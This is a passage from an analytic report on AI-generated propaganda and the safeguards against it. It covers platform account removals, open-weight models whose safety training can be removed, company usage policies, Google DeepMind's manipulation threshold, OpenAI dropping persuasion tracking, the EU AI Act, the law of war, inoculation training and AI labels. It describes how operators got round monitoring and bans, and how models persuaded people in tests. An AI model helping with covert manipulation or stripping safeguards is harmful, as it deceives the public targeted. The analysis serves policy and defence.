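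Social media platforms can act without knowing whether a model wrote a post, or which one. In the Takaichi case, removing fake accounts probably hurt the operators more than ChatGPT's refusal did. But attackers can exploit this kind of enforcement too, so a platform that removed accounts more readily would stop more propagandists but also silence more of the people they target. The same operators claimed to have provoked a critic called Hui Bo into angry replies on X, then filed thousands of complaints about those replies. They also claimed to have made dozens of copies of his account so that people searching for him would find a fake. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and copies of it appeared in searches.

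### The limit set by open-weight models

Once a model runs on someone else's computer, its developer cannot see the prompts, close an account or correct a fault in the safety training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, acknowledges that releasing a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) may let others remove any safeguards trained into it. The Huihui AI model in the NATO centre's test is an example.

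Experiments by Olejnik and by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an attacker producing propaganda loses little by switching to such a model. The attacker needs some technical skill and suitable hardware, which may deter a lone amateur but not a company with engineers. Monitoring can still take up careless operators' time and produce evidence about their methods.

### Usage policies and government customers

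The companies' terms of use forbid covert influence operations. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. These rules are broader than a ban on deception, since they also forbid using ChatGPT to campaign with honest, signed material. They give OpenAI a clear reason to close an account without first proving that the content is false.

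The rules are less clear for governments. The same OpenAI policies forbid national security and intelligence work only "without our review and approval", so OpenAI can permit it. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it could relax some restrictions for selected government agencies, for instance to let them analyse foreign intelligence, but that its ban on disinformation campaigns would still apply.

Military customers have pushed for fewer limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic publicly insisted on only two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, Special Operations Command could use a model to argue with foreign critics if doing so was legal, and the law permits a good deal of military propaganda.

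### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Besides usage policies, which apply to customers, a developer can set a risk threshold that commits it to act when a model becomes dangerous enough. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in the April 2026 version of its framework. A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations. These changes must also reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

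Because the definition refers to interactions, it covers a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous investment but not a model that writes 50 tweets for someone else to post. Most of the operations that AI companies have caught would fall outside the definition, however well they worked. The case of the Iranian exiles who held conversations through a copied account comes closer, but there was still a human between Claude and the target.

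The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially" and describes the threshold as exploratory. Google DeepMind also sets lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for misaligned models, which give earlier warning of less severe harm, but it has none for manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the threshold. The main evidence was an experiment with 610 British participants. Of these, 421 talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read cards with one-sided arguments. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and neither came near the level at which Google DeepMind would investigate more closely.

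The experiment was too small for the lack of a significant difference to mean much. Even if the 421 people had been split evenly between the two models, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more in an outcome that half of them showed. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues were much larger but tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. This is reassuring about calls for violence but less so about propaganda, which can take forms that are not overtly harmful, such as a sarcastic comment from an invented taxpayer.

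If a model did reach the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. The framework allows the company to take competitors into account, because releasing a model adds little risk if a similarly capable one with few safeguards is already available. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every developer applied it, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. According to the framework, many of its measures work only if the whole industry adopts them.

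The framework recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, on the grounds that harm from manipulation develops slowly and that society can defend itself. The second reason assumes that people can learn to resist manipulation, which researchers have tested with mixed results.

Google DeepMind has continued to assess manipulation in newer models, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on it, with separate testing by outsiders. The report's chapters on how well the model's safeguards cover misuse and withstand attack deal with cyberattacks and weapons but not manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

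King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has published the materials for its human experiments so that others can repeat them. King adds that the company wants to study audio, video and AI agents next, which would bring the tests closer to real campaigns. But the company still decides for itself whether a model has passed the risk threshold in its safety framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review of the April version, calls it an improvement but criticizes its "limited external accountability".

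### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical on every risk, and it could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o and its successor o1 medium for persuasion.

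In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations. The new framework tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. A severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly, because an election campaign takes months and researchers can rarely measure how many votes it changed.

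Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the change seemed a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Later experiments support his premise, since models from 2025 persuaded people better than campaign advertisements did. The experiments don't show that persuasion could cause harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework requires.

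OpenAI's investigators can act only after someone has misused a model, whereas a company must test a model for a tracked risk before releasing it. Google DeepMind agrees that manipulation does its harm slowly, but considers a threshold with moderate security enough. Its approach seems better, because a test costs little compared with training and can reveal a sudden increase in persuasiveness before millions of people talk to the model. Investigation is more useful against covert posts, which neither company's experiments measure.

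### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Legal limits apply even to a company that has dropped its own. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. To find a breach of its main prohibition, a regulator has to establish all of the following:

1. Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system.
2. The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
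3. The aim or the effect was to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. People took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

The third element covers effects as well as aims, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it meant no harm. The fourth is difficult to prove for a mass campaign. Suppose a campaign raises the share of people who don't vote from 20% to 21%. About one in 21 non-voters then stayed at home because of the campaign, but nobody can identify them. A regulator could argue that the campaign affected the group as a whole, but would still need a controlled comparison, which real campaigns almost never allow.

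The harm requirement excludes more cases. One network of AI-written fake accounts might persuade people after a flood that contaminated water is safe to drink, while another persuades voters to reject a tax. Both use the same techniques, but only the first leads to an obvious injury. Under the European Commission's guidelines, significant harm is mainly physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider its scale and duration. It is doubtful whether a voter tricked into opposing a tax has suffered significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues raise the related problem that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They count attempts at manipulation as well as results, partly because a developer can observe attempts before a model's release but not its eventual effects.

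A second prohibition, with the same harm test, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Confirmation bias and loss aversion are not on this list, because nearly everyone has them, but exploiting them can still violate the main prohibition as a manipulative technique. In the search for informants in Syria, Claude helped to look for people with money problems. That vulnerability fits the list, but the targets lived outside the Union.

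The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. Their developers will have to assess risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Tools that only help a campaign organise itself are exempt, provided that voters never see the output directly. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them until December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. For now, an AI system built to win votes faces few specific obligations under the Act if it causes no significant harm.

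The largest gap in the EU AI Act is its exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A private contractor that writes propaganda for an army is therefore exempt for that work, but the exemption would not cover selling the same software to a political party. On a literal reading, even a foreign army's campaign against Europeans falls outside the Act, though a foreign army would be unlikely to pay a fine even if the Act applied.

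Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A propaganda contractor with sales of €5 million would risk at most €350,000, which one profitable contract might cover.

### The EU's code of practice

The Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not follow it must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, together with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

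Its definition fits psychological warfare better than Article 5 does. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Both the minister with six advisers and an electorate would count. The definition mentions conversations as especially serious but does not exclude posts and articles.

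OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. OpenAI must therefore assess, for European regulators, a risk that its own framework stopped tracking three months before the code appeared. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement, and Meta refused to sign. The requirement also applies to powerful open-weight models. It can make a developer test a model before publishing the weights, and perhaps decide not to publish them, but it cannot control what people do with copies they have already downloaded.

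A signatory still designs its own tests and decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will judge a weak assessment.

### Propaganda in wartime

The law of war permits most psychological operations. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly allows ruses of war, including decoys and misinformation. An army may tell enemy soldiers that their generals have fled, even if this is false. It may use a language model to write the message, because the rules concern what the message does and do not mention the tool used to write it.

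Some kinds of message are illegal:

- A false promise of protection under the law of war, such as a fake offer of safe passage from the Red Cross, is perfidy if the purpose is to kill, injure or capture those who trust it.
- Threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians are forbidden.
- An occupying power may not use propaganda to get the people under its control to enlist in its forces.
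- Nobody may encourage war crimes.

In 1986, the International Court of Justice applied the last rule to *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*, a manual the CIA had produced for rebels in Nicaragua. The manual advised them to "neutralize" selected officials. The court found that by distributing it, the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law. A state that had a language model write a similar manual could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming the model.

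None of these rules protects people from having their biases exploited. They may permit a truthful leaflet that relies on loss aversion, a false rumour about food supplies or a campaign to exhaust people with contradictory stories, if none involves a forbidden threat or a false claim of protection. Legal scholars disagree about when a campaign that seriously harms civilians without violence breaks the general duty to spare them.

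Most cognitive warfare takes place outside armed conflict, where the law of war does not apply. International law still forbids states from using coercion to intervene in each other's affairs. Hacking a voting system to change the count would break this rule, but persuading voters with lies probably would not, because they still make the choice themselves. Some lawyers argue, however, that deception on a large enough scale takes that choice away.

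### Training people to recognise manipulation

Google DeepMind is confident in social defences and the law is weak against propaganda, so much of the protection depends on the audience. The best-studied way to prepare people is psychological inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines. It shows people a weak example of a manipulative tactic and explains how it works, so that they recognise stronger examples later.

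The largest test took place on YouTube. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues, some of them at Google, published a study of short videos about tactics such as emotional language, scapegoating and false choices. They showed two of the videos as advertisements and, within a day, asked viewers to identify the tactic in a made-up headline. About 22,000 people answered, including a comparison group that had not seen a video. The videos raised the share of correct answers by about five percentage points. At the lowest price, five cents a view, each additional correct answer cost about one dollar.

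That is cheap, but the experiment tested whether viewers could name a tactic in a quiz, which is easier than resisting it. It did not measure whether they later believed or shared less propaganda. The effect also fades. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, the benefit of an online game about fake news lasted at least three months when participants took regular tests, which probably reminded them of the lesson. Without those tests, it had largely worn off after two months. In a later series of experiments with more than 11,000 participants, Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos could still work after a month, the effects of games tended to fade faster, and reminders helped people remember what they had learned.

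A more serious criticism is that some training makes people suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from research on radar, separates the two possibilities. Let H be the share of manipulative posts that a person flags as manipulative, and F the share of honest posts that the person wrongly flags. The ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve. Suppose that people flag 60% of manipulative posts and 20% of honest ones before training, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If they flag 70% and 20% afterwards, d′ rises to about 1.4 and they have learned something. If they flag 70% and 28%, d′ is still 1.1. They catch more manipulation only because they distrust more of everything.

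Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games in this way in 2023 and found that the games mostly made people more suspicious overall. A 2025 analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, which combined 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants, instead found that inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without raising their general suspicion. Van der Linden, one of its co-authors, developed some of the training, but the analysis is more likely to be right on average because it uses more data. A particular game or video can still make people more suspicious of news in general.

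In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and similar measures on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. A poorly designed defence would therefore help an attacker who wants people to distrust everything.

Training on tactics also prepares people for only some of what AI models do. Recognising scapegoating helps little against a chatbot that makes 20 plausible claims about the cost of a policy, several of them false. The warning Orchinik and Rand tested, about how models can select the information they present, seems better suited to that case.

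### Labels on AI-written messages

Labelling a message as AI-written is simpler than training people, but it appears to have almost no effect on persuasion. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, even though more than nine in ten participants believed them. This is reasonable if people were responding to the arguments, since machine authorship doesn't make an argument worse.

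Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". A newspaper that disclosed its use of AI would therefore lose some trust, and a propagandist could avoid that loss by not disclosing it.

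The AI Act requires a disclosure when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Honest publishers will probably comply, but people running a covert operation already lie about who is speaking and have no reason to disclose their use of AI. Labels on some messages may even help such an operation, because readers may assume that a person wrote the messages without labels. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020, when warnings on false news made headlines without a warning seem more accurate.

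Identifying the organisation behind a message would probably be more useful than identifying the software, because readers would learn something about the organisation's motives. Even that may not be enough when readers can't check the advice, as the Bayreuth experiment with the bank's chatbot showed.

### Novices, contractors and states

Each safeguard's effectiveness depends on what the attacker has to lose and which alternatives are available. The ratings below are judgments based on this evidence, because nobody has run controlled tests of the safeguards against real attackers.

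| Safeguard | Novice | Contractor | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by AI companies | Often enough to stop them | A delay | Little effect on careful operators |
| Company rules | Some deterrence | Grounds for a ban | Little effect; exceptions possible for some agencies |
| Law | Some deterrence | Strongest where clients or assets are within reach | Weak, and military uses are largely exempt |
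| Removal of fake accounts | Often enough to stop them | Higher costs | Higher costs |
| Training and warnings | Small reduction in effect | Small reduction in effect | Small reduction in effect |

A novice who uses ChatGPT or Claude under their own name is easy to ban and has few followers to lose. Once banned, some will give up and others will download an open-weight model, but those who continue still have to build an audience while social media platforms remove their accounts. That difficulty probably stops more amateurs than any rule about AI.

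A ban won't stop a contractor, as the return of the Stop News operators shows, but a contractor has a reputation, bank accounts, employees and clients. A court can seize its money or punish the politician who hired it. The Turkish company that profiled Malaysian voters and the French agency with its 70 false news sites would be more vulnerable to legal action than GoLaxy, whose main customers are the authorities that would have to prosecute it. Public exposure can also lose a contractor business, since a client who reads that a campaign's videos got four views may not renew the contract, although exposing a successful campaign could advertise the company.

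A state can run its own models, ignore foreign fines and replace the accounts it loses. The remaining safeguards can raise its costs and reduce its audience, but their value depends on whether they last through a long campaign. The effect of a single round of training videos before one election will have partly worn off by the next.

When a state targets a few officials, most of these safeguards hardly apply. There may be no fake accounts for a platform to remove, and an AI company has no record of a model run on the state's own computers. The officials' staff can still use a separate channel to check that a message came from its named sender, and ask someone who has not seen the message to assess the same facts. Both precautions work equally well whether a model or a person wrote the message.
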